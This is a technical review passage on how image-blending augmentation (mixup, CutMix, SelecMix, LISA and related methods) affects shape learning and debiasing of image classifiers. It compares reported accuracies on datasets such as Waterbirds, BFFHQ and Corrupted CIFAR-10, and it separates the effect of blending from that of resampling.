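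A network that relies more on shape is not always more robust. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, trained one network with edge drawings and another with photographs repainted in the style of paintings. The first relied more on shape, yet it classified 62.0% of damaged photographs correctly, compared with 77.6% for the second. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reaches the same conclusion.

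#### The cue-conflict test

Outside debiasing, the usual measure of shape learning is the cue-conflict test from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). Each test picture combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. If a network names the shape n_s times and the texture n_t times, its shape score is

n_s / (n_s + n_t).

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, applied this test to networks that shared the ResNet-50 design but were trained in different ways on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Eight used training recipes that mix pairs of images or mask parts of them. They also tested the networks on a new set of pictures, each showing only a shape or only a texture. The score on these pictures is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct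 class in the network's ranking of all classes. It is 1 if the correct class always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Measure | Baseline | Eight mixing recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 76.1% | 77.5% to 80.3% |
| Shape score, cue-conflict test | 22.2% | 18.6% to 21.7% |
| Score on pure shapes | 0.56 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Score on pure textures | 0.57 | 0.60 to 0.74 |

Every mixing recipe slightly reduced the network's reliance on shape, as measured by the older test, but made it much better at recognising shapes, as measured by the newer one.

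There are good reasons to trust the newer result more. In the cue-conflict pictures, people correctly named the shape 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time, compared with 99% and 87% for the new pictures. The older score is also a ratio, so a network that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that names 80% and 20%. For example, Kim and colleagues report that a network trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input had a shape score of 74% in the cue-conflict test but recognised pure shapes less well than the baseline (0.43 against 0.56).

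This is still weak evidence about mixup. The recipes bundle several changes, and half of them also distort textures. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) shows how much such changes can matter. Random cropping made networks rely more on texture, while colour distortion, blur and noise made them rely more on shape. A network trained with strong colour distortion, blur, noise and milder cropping had a shape score of 55.2%, which rose to 62.2% with longer training. Kim and colleagues had expected the mixing recipes to favour shape and treated the result as a sign that their test works. The recipes also weren't designed for debiasing, and they don't pair images by a spurious attribute or give a counter-example the larger weight.

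Mummadi and colleagues trained one network on edge drawings in painted styles and another on equal blends of such drawings and ordinary photographs. On 100 test pictures, the first network gave 55 shape answers and the second gave 22. This difference is not direct evidence that averaging images with conflicting labels harms the learning of shape, because the blends did not combine objects from two classes. The blending was also meant to restore the photographs' texture, which gives a network another cue to use.

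#### Distorted photographs

*Manifold Mixup* (2018) provides indirect evidence, and only on plain mixup. The table shows the accuracy it reports, in percent, for networks trained on undistorted CIFAR-100 photographs and tested on rotated or sheared ones. The ordinary mixup column is for the version with uniformly distributed mixing weights. Manifold Mixup blends the network's internal features instead of pixels.

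| Distortion at test time | No mixup | Ordinary mixup | Manifold Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 20° | 53.0 | 55.6 | 60.1 |
| Rotation up to 40° | 33.8 | 37.7 | 42.1 |
| Shearing up to 28.6° | 55.9 | 58.2 | 62.9 |
| Shearing up to 57.3° | 35.7 | 39.3 | 44.3 |

Ordinary mixup improved accuracy by 2 to 4 points under every distortion. If double outlines had badly damaged the learning of shape, accuracy would have been more likely to drop. But rotation and shearing leave much of an object's colour and texture intact, so a network could also do well by relying on those. Manifold Mixup's larger gains are consistent with averaging pixels doing some harm, but they could equally come from stronger regularisation.

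### What same-label and different-label blends reveal

Hwang and colleagues tested SelecMix's two rules separately. Both rules create a double outline, but only the different-label rule combines objects from two classes in one image. Comparing the two rules can therefore show whether conflicting labels do extra harm, but not whether double outlines are harmful in general.

The table shows accuracy in percent. "Estimated" means the auxiliary model chose the pairs, and "true" means the method had the real attribute labels. LISA also had the real labels.

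| Dataset | Counter-examples | SelecMix estimated, same label | SelecMix estimated, different label | SelecMix true, same label | SelecMix true, different label | LISA true, same label | LISA true, different label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 58.5 | 71.2 | 58.1 | 72.0 | 49.0 | 52.3 |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 74.6 | 81.9 | 72.3 | 81.9 | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 83.2 | 85.9 | 82.4 | 86.0 | 78.3 | 79.7 |
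| Colored MNIST | 5% | 89.3 | 90.5 | 90.1 | 88.7 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 37.2 | 35.2 | 36.1 | 35.5 | 33.3 | 29.6 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 41.4 | 37.7 | 40.6 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 34.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 48.0 | 42.8 | 46.7 | 43.1 | 45.8 | 40.5 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 54.4 | 49.6 | 53.9 | 48.4 | 53.4 | 47.6 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 66.2 | 70.3 | 67.7 | 77.4 | 63.2 | 58.9 |

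Networks can still learn to recognise objects from different-label blends. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, these blends did worse than same-label blends but still beat ordinary training by 8 to 12 points with estimated pairs. Morerio and colleagues also got their best results on that dataset from pairs chosen regardless of class, most of which would have combined two classes. Some of these gains may come from showing counter-examples more often, so blending labels could still do moderate harm to shape learning, but not severe harm.

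With estimated pairs, blending images with different labels worked better on Colored MNIST and BFFHQ, while blending images with the same label worked better on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Harm from conflicting outlines would explain the Corrupted CIFAR-10 result, but there are other possible causes.

#### Wrongly chosen pairs

The first is that the auxiliary model chooses some pairs wrongly. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, same-label blends with estimated pairs led by 2.0, 3.6, 5.2 and 4.8 points at counter-example shares of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. With true attribute labels, the lead was 0.6, 1.3, 3.6 and 5.5 points. Better pairs nearly closed the gap at 0.5% and 1%, leaving a difference about as large as the variation between runs. They narrowed the gap at 2% but not at 5%.

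In another experiment, badly chosen pairs hurt different-label blends more than same-label blends. Hwang and colleagues combined SelecMix with LfF on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% counter-examples and tried several ways of choosing pairs. With true attribute labels, both kinds of blend reached 41.7% accuracy. With three measures based on LfF's own auxiliary model, which captures the type of damage less well, same-label blends scored 38.6% to 40.8% and different-label blends 31.0% to 34.2%.

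Different-label pairs may be worse affected partly because they are harder to find. The auxiliary model must recognise the same type of damage on two different kinds of object, and Hwang and colleagues found that LfF's model was particularly poor at this. Each mistake may also do more harm. If the same-label rule selects two ordinary dogs, the blend still shows only dogs and has the right label, but if the different-label rule selects an ordinary dog and an ordinary ship, the blend shows two objects and its dominant damage still predicts its label.

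The tie with true labels occurred in the combination with LfF, where the network also trained on the original images and so saw plenty of single, clean outlines. With estimated pairs, the lead of same-label blends was also smaller in this combination (1.1 to 2.4 points) than when the network trained only on blends (2.0 to 5.2 points). The clean outlines may have made up for the conflicting ones. But the blends also had only a tenth of the originals' weight in the loss, which would shrink any difference between the rules.

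#### Labels and weights

Labelling is a second possible cause. For same-label pairs, SelecMix and LISA differ only in how they weight the images, but for different-label pairs they also differ in how they label the mixture. If the larger weight helps both kinds of pair equally, any additional gain for different-label pairs comes from copying one image's label.

Changing from LISA's rules to SelecMix's produced an additional gain on both artificial datasets. On Colored MNIST with 0.5% counter-examples, accuracy rose by 9 points for same-label pairs and by 20 points for different-label pairs. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the gains were 3 and 6 points, respectively. With 5% counter-examples, the difference was small or absent.

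So soft labels probably explain some of the poor results of different-label blends under LISA. They may do so without damaging the learning of shape, because they also reward the use of colour, as in the example of the red 0 and red 7.

The largest change is on BFFHQ, where models trained on different-label blends scored 58.9% under LISA and 77.4% under SelecMix. This change is also the hardest to interpret, because SelecMix's blends can reverse the link between gender and age, and a model that learned the reversed link would score higher on BFFHQ's test set. LISA's soft labels pair each gender about equally with "young" and "old", so there is no reversed link to learn. Some of the 18.5 points may therefore reflect a new reliance on gender rather than better recognition of age.

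#### The gap that remains at 5%

With true attribute labels and copied labels, different-label blends still trailed by 5.5 points on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% counter-examples, which neither cause explains. Conflicting outlines could be responsible, as could a reversal like the one on BFFHQ. If most dogs are blurred, different-label blends of two blurred pictures usually have a label other than "dog", so the network may learn that blur means "not a dog". Same-label blends should make this less likely, because many of the pictures labelled "dog" still contain a faint blurred dog.

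This would hurt accuracy on bias-aligned test images. Morerio and colleagues' figures implied a loss of about 34 points on such images for blends of counter-examples alone. If bias-aligned images make up a tenth of the test set, a loss of that size would account for 3.4 of the 5.5 points. Hwang and colleagues do not report accuracy on bias-aligned images for each rule, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

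The advantage of different-label blends over same-label blends also shrank on Colored MNIST as counter-examples became more common. With true attribute labels, different-label blends were 14 points ahead at 0.5% counter-examples and 4 points ahead at 2%. At 5% they were 1 point behind, which is within the variation between runs. This may be because the extra variety from combining classes matters most when counter-examples are scarce.

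#### Differences between the datasets

The overall pattern with estimated pairs does fit the double-outline argument. Colored MNIST digits and BFFHQ faces are centred, and the digits are also similar in size, so in a blend many edges fall close together. Objects in CIFAR-10 photographs vary much more in position, size and pose. Different-label blends did better on the first two datasets and worse on the third.

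But the datasets differ in other ways that could produce this pattern. BFFHQ has two classes, not ten, and a model could score well on its test set by reversing the spurious rule. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, the spurious attribute is the type of corruption, and some types, including blur, pixelation and elastic distortion, change edges. Blending two blurred pictures therefore affects both the attribute and the object, whereas blending two red digits leaves the colour unchanged.

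Hwang and colleagues also used different networks for different datasets. For the two photographic datasets, they used ResNet18, a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns, such as edges, anywhere in the picture. For Colored MNIST, they used a simple three-layer network that instead learns a separate weight for every pixel position. Its success with centred digits is therefore weak evidence of how well a convolutional network copes with two overlapping outlines. Training the same convolutional network on coloured digits, once with the digits centred and once with them shifted at random, would test the argument more directly.

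## Can training images be combined without averaging their pixels?

Averaging pixels leaves two overlapping outlines in every blend. Researchers have combined images in several other ways, most of which keep the main object's outline intact. To stop a network from using a spurious attribute, the new image must also show the object with an attribute associated with a different class, and its label must match the object.

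### Pasting a patch

Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, replaced a rectangle of one image with the same rectangle from another. Let M be a grid with a 1 where the first image stays and a 0 inside the rectangle. Then

x̃ = M ⊙ x₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and λ is now the share of the area that the first image keeps. At λ = 0.75 the rectangle has half the image's width and half its height, and the second image gets a quarter of the label. The operation adds almost nothing to the cost of training.

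On ImageNet, CutMix reduced a ResNet-50 network's error from 23.7% to 21.4%, while plain mixup reduced it to 22.6%. Yun and colleagues argue that mixup's images look unnatural and ambiguous up close. In their tests, the networks' accuracy at locating objects was 46.3% after ordinary training, slightly lower after mixup (45.8%) and slightly higher after CutMix (47.3%).

The rectangle's position is random, so it may miss the object. *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (2022) illustrates this with a patch that was cut from a dog picture but contains no dog, although the mixed label still includes a share for "dog". On biased data this is worse than an ordinary wrong label, because it reinforces the correlation that debiasing is meant to remove. Suppose the patch comes from a waterbird picture and contains only water. The new image shows a landbird and some water, but its label is 25% "waterbird".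 Only the water can account for that 25%, so the model learns to predict "waterbird" from water.

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* tested a baseline of mixup, CutMix and colour changes, and the results fit this account. On Waterbirds, the baseline's worst-group accuracy was 74.3%, against 74.9% for ordinary training. When the training set contained no counter-examples, the baseline lowered accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%. On six tasks with dog breeds in different landscapes, it lowered accuracy by 22 to 58 points. Accuracy on the validation set barely changed, so the networks had not simply failed to learn. The paper suggests that the augmentation may have strengthened their reliance on the background, though CutMix may not be the main cause among the three.

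CutMix can help when the training data has no planted correlation. *Enhance Image Classification via Inter-Class Image Mixup with Diffusion Model* (2024) trained networks on the original bird photographs and tested them on Waterbirds. CutMix raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 56.7% to 60.1%.

*An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) describes two later versions, Attentive CutMix and SaliencyMix, which try to take the patch from the informative part of the image. But if a biased network chooses the patch, it may choose the lake. A simpler precaution is to combine only images of the same class. Pasting a patch of forest from one waterbird picture into another keeps the label correct and weakens the link between waterbirds and water. LISA used CutMix with its own pairing rules on CelebA, where it did far better than ordinary training.

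### Averaging inside the network

Manifold Mixup runs two images through the first k layers of a network, averages the results and lets the remaining layers finish the job. If g_k(x) is the output of layer k for image x, the blend is

h̃ = λg_k(x₁) + (1 − λ)g_k(x₂),

with the labels averaged in the same proportion. The method picks k at random during training.

Averaging a network's internal features instead of pixels can reduce double outlines, but how well it works depends on the layer. The network's first operation is a set of linear filters, and averaging their outputs for two images gives the same result as filtering the averaged image, so both outlines remain. Deeper layers respond to larger patterns, such as a wing, and depend less on the exact position of edges. But if the network already relies on the background, its deeper layers may contain little information about anything else.

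On ordinary photographs, Manifold Mixup did about as well as mixup. Yun and colleagues measured errors of 22.5% for Manifold Mixup and 22.6% for mixup on ImageNet, and 16.1% and 15.6% on CIFAR-100. When pairs are chosen at random, nearly all of them still contain two bias-aligned examples, whichever layer is averaged.

The closest test on biased data compared InterpoLL, a method for text by Korakakis and colleagues, with LISA. InterpoLL did better, but the two methods also use different weights, so averaging internal representations may not explain the difference.

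### Shape from one image, texture from another

Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, combined images by style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another. Their example has the shape of a chimpanzee and the texture of a lemon. They drew the pairs at random and gave each new image a soft label:

ỹ = 0.8 × (label of the shape) + 0.2 × (label of the texture).

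Training used the new images alongside the originals, which doubled the number of images in each pass. The accuracy of a ResNet-152 on ImageNet rose from 78.6% to 79.8%. Training for twice as long on the originals gave 79.1%, so a fairer estimate of the gain is 0.7 points. On Stylized-ImageNet, a set of photographs repainted in other styles, accuracy rose from 11.3% to 22.4%.

The choice of labels also mattered. With labels for the shape alone, the same network stayed at 78.6% on ImageNet. On other datasets, shape-only labels helped with sketches, texture-only labels helped with photographs of materials, and using both labels helped with both kinds of image.

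Li and colleagues wanted a network that uses shape and texture together, which is different from removing a spurious attribute. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, the spurious attribute is image damage, which is a kind of texture. If most dogs are blurred, a sharp ship redrawn with a dog picture's blur would get a label that is 20% "dog", which rewards the network for using the blur. Labelling the image only as a ship would avoid this. Even then, style transfer could only help against attributes it changes, and it leaves a face's gender largely unchanged.

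### Swapping the spurious attribute

Instead of exchanging texture in general, Kim, Lee and Choo (2021), in *BiaSwap*, tried to exchange whatever attribute a biased classifier had learned:

1. Train a classifier to rely on the easiest features, using a loss like that of LfF's auxiliary model.
2. Score each training image by the gap between its correctness (1 or 0) and the classifier's highest confidence. An image that it classifies correctly with 98% confidence scores 0.02, and one that it gets wrong with 95% confidence scores 0.95.
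3. Treat images with above-average scores as counter-examples.
4. Train an image translator that splits a picture into content and style, and judge the style mainly on patches where the biased classifier looks.
5. Combine the content of a bias-aligned example with the style of a counter-example, and keep the first image's label.

In one result, a young woman becomes a young man with the same sunglasses and smile. The image has no overlapping outlines, and its label does not need to be averaged.

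BiaSwap did better than training on images restyled as paintings, a method that changes texture without regard to the spurious attribute. The table gives unbiased accuracy in percent. Counter-examples made up 1% of Colored MNIST and BFFHQ in these tests, twice the usual share for BFFHQ.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Painting styles | BiaSwap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 48.8 | 40.8 | 83.7 |
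| BFFHQ | 74.9 | 69.9 | 79.0 |
| BAR (six actions) | 49.6 | 50.5 | 52.4 |

The gain is large for digits and small for photographs. On BFFHQ, BiaSwap classified 99.1% of the bias-aligned test images correctly but only 58.9% of the counter-examples. This 40-point gap means that the network still relied heavily on gender, although it lost no accuracy on the bias-aligned images, whereas LfF's accuracy on them fell to 59.9%.

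BiaSwap and SelecMix do not appear in the same experiment, but both papers tested LfF, which allows a rough comparison. At 1% counter-examples, BiaSwap beat LfF by 14 points on Colored MNIST and SelecMix beat it by 5. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, BiaSwap led by 3 points and SelecMix by 8. The datasets and training details differ, so the exact margins mean little, but the pattern is plausible because recolouring a digit is much easier than undoing one kind of image damage and applying another. Kim and colleagues say that image translation is still difficult when the bias combines several attributes or there are few training images.

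#### Swapping features instead of pictures

DFA, the method of Lee and colleagues, does not produce a picture at all. It trains two encoders, which turn an image into two lists of numbers, z_i for the object and z_b for the spurious attribute. The attribute encoder learns mainly from easy images, and the object encoder gives extra weight to images that the attribute encoder finds hard. DFA then shuffles the attribute lists within each batch:

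[z_i, z_b] → [z_i, z̃_b],

where z̃_b comes from another image. The object classifier must still give the label that belongs to z_i. With a perfect separation, the object code of a red 0 and the colour code of a blue 1 would together act as a blue 0, made from two bias-aligned examples. This draws on the many digit shapes among the bias-aligned examples, whereas SelecMix reuses the few shapes among the counter-examples.

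Swapping is useful only once the two lists hold different information, so Lee and colleagues waited 10,000 training steps before starting it. The table shows what each part added, measured by percent accuracy on the unbiased digits and on the BFFHQ counter-examples.

| Training | Colored MNIST, 1% | BFFHQ, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.1 | 56.9 |
| Two encoders, no swapping | 74.0 | 59.4 |
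| Swapping from the start | 72.3 | 61.3 |
| Swapping after 10,000 steps | 81.7 | 63.9 |

On the digits, the two encoders with extra weight on hard images accounted for 22 of the 30 points gained, and delayed swapping added the other 8. On BFFHQ, the full method gained 7 points.

#### Why separation fails on faces

Lee and colleagues found that the attribute classifier identified colour correctly 98% of the time and image damage 74% of the time. It identified gender in BFFHQ correctly 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing, so shuffling those lists is very unlikely to have combined one person's age with another person's gender.

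Separating age from gender is difficult because the labels don't force a network to store them separately. Suppose a network stores age plus gender in one number and age minus gender in another. These hold the same information as one number for age and one for gender, so the network can classify just as well, but swapping either number changes both age and gender. Nearly all training images show young women or older men, and for these a list that holds gender predicts the label as well as one that holds age, so only the 96 counter-examples distinguish the two.

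DFA therefore depends on the attribute being learned first. That works for colour, which is simple and is the same all over a digit. But gender and age are both spread across the face, in the skin, the hair and the shape of the jaw. Hwang and colleagues call separation an ill-posed problem and avoid it by blending whole images.

In their experiments, SelecMix led DFA by 10 points on BFFHQ (71.6% against 61.6%). Part of that lead may come from SelecMix reversing the link between gender and age, which DFA's random swaps don't tend to do. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, where such a reversal is less of a concern, SelecMix led by 5 to 8 points.

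### Putting the object on another background

When the spurious attribute is a separate part of the picture, an alternative to averaging is to cut pictures apart and recombine the pieces. Pasting a landbird from a forest picture onto the lake from a waterbird picture creates a counter-example. This can break the correlation, which averaging two bias-aligned examples of different classes can never do.

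Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, did this without anyone outlining the birds. They began with a network from ordinary training and computed how much each pixel contributed to its prediction. They then hid the least important pixels in steps of 20% of the image, and stopped just before the loss began to rise steeply. What remained was the region the network relied on. If m₁ and m₂ mark these regions in two images of different classes, the combined image is

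x̃ = m₁x₁ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)x₂ + (1 − m₁)m₂b.

The first term keeps the object from image 1, the second takes the surroundings from image 2, and the third fills the hole left by the object in image 2 with the average colour b. The combined image keeps the label of image 1. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues used only images with a low loss, most of them bias-aligned, and retrained just the last layer of the network.

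The formula assumes that the network relied on the object. On Waterbirds it relied mostly on the object, though it also used the background. On Dominoes, which joins a picture of a car or truck to a handwritten digit that usually matches it, the network relied on the digit. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues therefore tried both assumptions and kept the one with the better worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires attribute labels for that set. According to the supplement to *Decompose-and-Compose*, the wrong assumption reduced worst-group validation accuracy from 88.4% to 22.6% on Waterbirds and from 89.2% to 19.6% on Dominoes.

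The next table compares worst-group accuracy, in percent, with LISA's, which is taken from earlier papers. The task in MetaShift is to distinguish cats from dogs photographed near different pieces of furniture and other objects.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | LISA | Decompose-and-Compose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8 | 89.2 | 92.3 |
| MetaShift | 61.3 | 59.8 | 78.3 |
| CelebA | 41.7 | 89.3 | 81.9 |

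Only the Waterbirds row is clearly a comparison with pixel averaging, because LISA used CutMix on CelebA. On Waterbirds, cutting and pasting scored 3 points higher than LISA and needed far fewer attribute labels, since LISA needs one for every training image. Retraining took about 19 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the time to train the first network, compared with 58 minutes for JTT.

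The approach works less well on CelebA. Hair defines the class, but its length and volume also correlate with its colour, and cutting up the image cannot separate the hair's volume from the hair. The network's attention also missed part of the hair, so some of it was left in the supposed background. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues say that their method is for spurious parts of an image, not for attributes of the object such as a digit's colour.

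AutoBackSwap, the method of *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, locates the bird with a small detector instead of the network's attention. People mark which squares of a coarse grid contain the bird in 287 pictures, about 5% of the Waterbirds training set, and the detector learns to do the same for the rest. A second network fills the hole left by cutting out each bird, and the method then pastes the bird onto a background from a randomly chosen class.

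This method works even when the training set has no counter-examples. In that setting, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.2%, compared with 33.4% for ordinary training and 79.1% for the best competing method, which had exact outlines of every bird. Filling the holes with the picture's average colour lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Marking too many squares as bird also did little harm, but marking too few made accuracy drop sharply, presumably because pieces of bird remained in backgrounds that were then placed behind birds of the other class.

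### Generating new images

Cut-and-paste pictures can look unnatural, for example when a duck floats above a lawn. A *diffusion model*, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, can draw a more natural scene. Researchers have used these models in two opposite ways, to make counter-examples and to make more bias-aligned examples.

#### Making counter-examples

Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, isolate the part of the image that defines the class and use a diffusion model to combine it with elements from other classes. They then use the original network's predictions, and the regions it relies on, to discard images that did not turn out as intended. Li, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, generate new training images from the regions a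 classifier wrongly attends to, without attribute labels. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) adapts a text-to-image model to produce faces for each combination of class and attribute, which requires naming the attribute first.

*Enhance Image Classification via Inter-Class Image Mixup with Diffusion Model* introduces Diff-Mix, the method most similar to mixup, which uses a diffusion model to mix images across classes. In the Waterbirds test described above, Diff-Mix reached 63.2% accuracy on waterbirds on land, 3 points more than CutMix. On landbirds on water, CutMix reached 74.7% and Diff-Mix 74.4%. The networks were trained on ordinary bird photographs, so these results reflect how well they handle unfamiliar backgrounds more than how well they avoid relying on a correlation in the training data.

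A diffusion model can also learn the spurious correlation. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) explains that a model trained to produce images for a given condition copies the joint pattern of conditions and images, including the spurious part. For example, a model asked for a waterbird will probably draw water too. Earlier corrections to the training loss required training a new diffusion model for every desired balance of the data. The paper's method, DR-Diff, fine-tunes an existing model instead.

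#### Making bias-aligned examples on purpose

In *Diffusing DeBias*, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) used this weakness to keep the auxiliary model from memorising counter-examples. They trained a diffusion model on the biased dataset and generated 1,000 mostly bias-aligned images per class. They then trained the auxiliary model on those images alone, so it had no real counter-examples to memorise.

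They used this model in two ways. First, they treated the real training images that the model misclassified with a high loss as counter-examples, and passed the resulting groups to Group DRO. Second, they replaced LfF's own auxiliary model with it. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, accuracy on counter-examples for BFFHQ and average accuracy for BAR, all in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | With Group DRO | With LfF's weighting |
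|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.6 | 90.8 | 91.6 |
| BFFHQ | 60.1 | 74.7 | 70.9 |
| BAR | 51.9 | 70.4 | 72.8 |

The best BFFHQ score in this paper is 3 points above SelecMix's 71.6%, but its score for ordinary training is also 4 points higher than SelecMix's. The gains over ordinary training are therefore similar, at 14.5 points in this paper and 15.4 for SelecMix.

Ciranni and colleagues report that the auxiliary model sorted training images correctly 89% of the time on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ. If these figures count every training image equally, they are lower than the 95% and 99.5% that would come from calling every image bias-aligned. In that case, the model must have mislabeled many bias-aligned images as bias-conflicting. The debiasing still worked, as it did with the rough splits of Morerio and colleagues.

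The diffusion model is slow to train. For BFFHQ, it took about 14 hours on one graphics processor, even with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Ciranni and colleagues also warn that the generated images may be poor when the training set is very small. They did not try their auxiliary model with blending, although SelecMix could use a model of this kind to find its pairs.

### What each method has to know

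The alternatives differ in what someone must supply before training. SelecMix needs real counter-examples, but not attribute labels or the location of the object.

| Method | Attribute labels | Location of the object | Real counter-examples in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix, Manifold Mixup | no | no | yes, and random pairs rarely include them |
| Shape and texture | no, but the attribute must be a texture | no | no |
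| BiaSwap | no | no, but it locates the attribute | yes, or at least less typical images |
| DFA | no | no | yes, to train the object encoder |
| Decompose-and-Compose | on validation images | yes, from the network's attention | no |
| AutoBackSwap | no | yes, marked by hand in a few hundred images | no |
| Diffusing DeBias | no | no | yes, for the final training |

If there are no counter-examples to blend, a separate background can still be cut away, and the results on Waterbirds favour doing so. Gender in a face or the colour of a digit cannot be cut away because it does not occupy a separate region of the image. Those attributes require either blending whole images or relying on a model to change the attribute. The second approach has worked much better for colour than for gender.

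## Does the benefit come from blending or from showing counter-examples more often?

Blending each training image with a counter-example changes training in two ways. The network trains on blends instead of ordinary images, and counter-examples appear far more often. *Resampling* makes only the second change, by showing some training images more often than others without altering them. In *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2024) asked how much of the improvement comes from showing counter-examples more often.

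Teney and colleagues softened their claim over time. In the 2023 preprint, they credited resampling with much of the improvement in earlier work, but in the abstract for the 2024 conference version, they credited it with some. Teney had also worked on SelecMix, so the objection doesn't come from an opponent of blending.

### How a pairing rule changes the data

The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds on land backgrounds and 184 on water, and 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 on water. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports that 98.4% of images with land backgrounds show a landbird and 85.2% of those with water backgrounds show a waterbird.

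Now give every image a partner with the same background but a different class. There are 3,554 images on land, and each of the resulting pairs contains one landbird and one waterbird. The 1,241 images on water form pairs in the same way. Counting both members of every pair, the shares are

½ × 3,554/4,795 = 37.1% for each kind of bird on land

½ × 1,241/4,795 = 12.9% for each kind of bird on water.

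Half of the pictures on either background now show landbirds, so the background no longer predicts the class. Nobody has blended anything yet. The same calculation for other rules gives these shares, in percent:

| How the images are chosen | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Waterbird, water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they stand | 73.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 22.0 |
| Different class, any background | 47.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
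| Same class, different background | 38.4 | 38.4 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Same background, different class | 37.1 | 12.9 | 37.1 | 12.9 |
| All four groups equally | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Both of LISA's rules break the link between bird type and background. The same-class rule leaves landbirds at 77% of the data, while the same-background rule also makes the two classes equally common. Teney and colleagues counted the images that each rule actually drew and got nearly these shares.

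Their theorem covers the simplest rule, which only requires the two images to have different classes. Let p_i be the share of class i among C classes. If the partner is equally likely to come from any of the other classes, the share of class i among the partners is

p̃_i = (1 − p_i)/(C − 1).

Subtracting 1/C, the share that every class would have if all were equally common, gives

p̃_i − 1/C = −(p_i − 1/C)/(C − 1).

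A class that is too common in the data is therefore too rare among the partners, and by no more than the original excess. Averaging the two sets of shares brings every class closer to 1/C. The theorem states this in terms of entropy H, which is highest when all classes are equally common:

H(p) ≤ H((p + p̃)/2).

With two classes, the imbalance among the partners exactly cancels the imbalance in the original data, so each class ends up with half of the data. With three classes at 80%, 10% and 10%, the partners are split 10%, 45% and 45%, and averaging these with the original shares gives 45%, 27.5% and 27.5%. Drawing the partner from all images outside the class, without first choosing a class, gives 48.9%, 25.6% and 25.6%, which is still much more even than the original data.

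The theorem alone does not explain the gain on Waterbirds. Pairing images only by different class balances the classes perfectly, as the second row of the table shows, but 95% of the images still have the usual background. The extra condition on the background removes the correlation between class and background.

### The same pairs without blending

To separate the effect of blending from that of resampling, Teney and colleagues chose pairs by a rule but left them unblended. They put the two images into the training batch one after the other and dropped half of the batch at random to keep its size the same. Any difference between this version and ordinary training must come from resampling, and any difference between this version and the blended one must come from blending. Earlier studies of selective mixup left out this control.

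They ran it on five datasets where selective mixup had already shown improvements, testing every combination of rules, usually with nine runs each. They also reran all the standard methods in their own code, because published scores for supposedly identical methods differed considerably. They published the results as bar charts, so it is easier to see which method did better than by how much.

On Waterbirds, resampling accounted for the whole gain. The best blending rule, which combined images with the same background but different classes, did no better than showing the four groups equally often without blending. The rules also ranked in a similar order with and without blending. Plain mixup had lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training, as Yao and colleagues also found.

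According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), the Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds, so the link between bird and background disappears there. Teney and colleagues describe the link as reversed, but this error doesn't affect their conclusion, since resampling produces equal groups.

The results on **CivilComments**, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, favoured blending even less. Pairing comments with the same identity but different classes worked clearly better than the other pairing rules when the pairs were blended, but it worked better still without blending. None of the variants that Teney and colleagues tried beat showing every combination of class and identity equally often. Their conclusion still lists CivilComments among the datasets where blending is sometimes useful, which may be true for the weaker rules.

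**Yearbook** is the best evidence for blending among the five. The task is to classify school portraits as male or female, training on portraits from 1930 to 1970 and testing on later ones. Plain mixup did slightly worse than ordinary training. Without blending, the only rules that helped were those requiring different classes, because they evened out the classes. With blending, requiring different classes no longer helped, but blending portraits of the same class clearly did.

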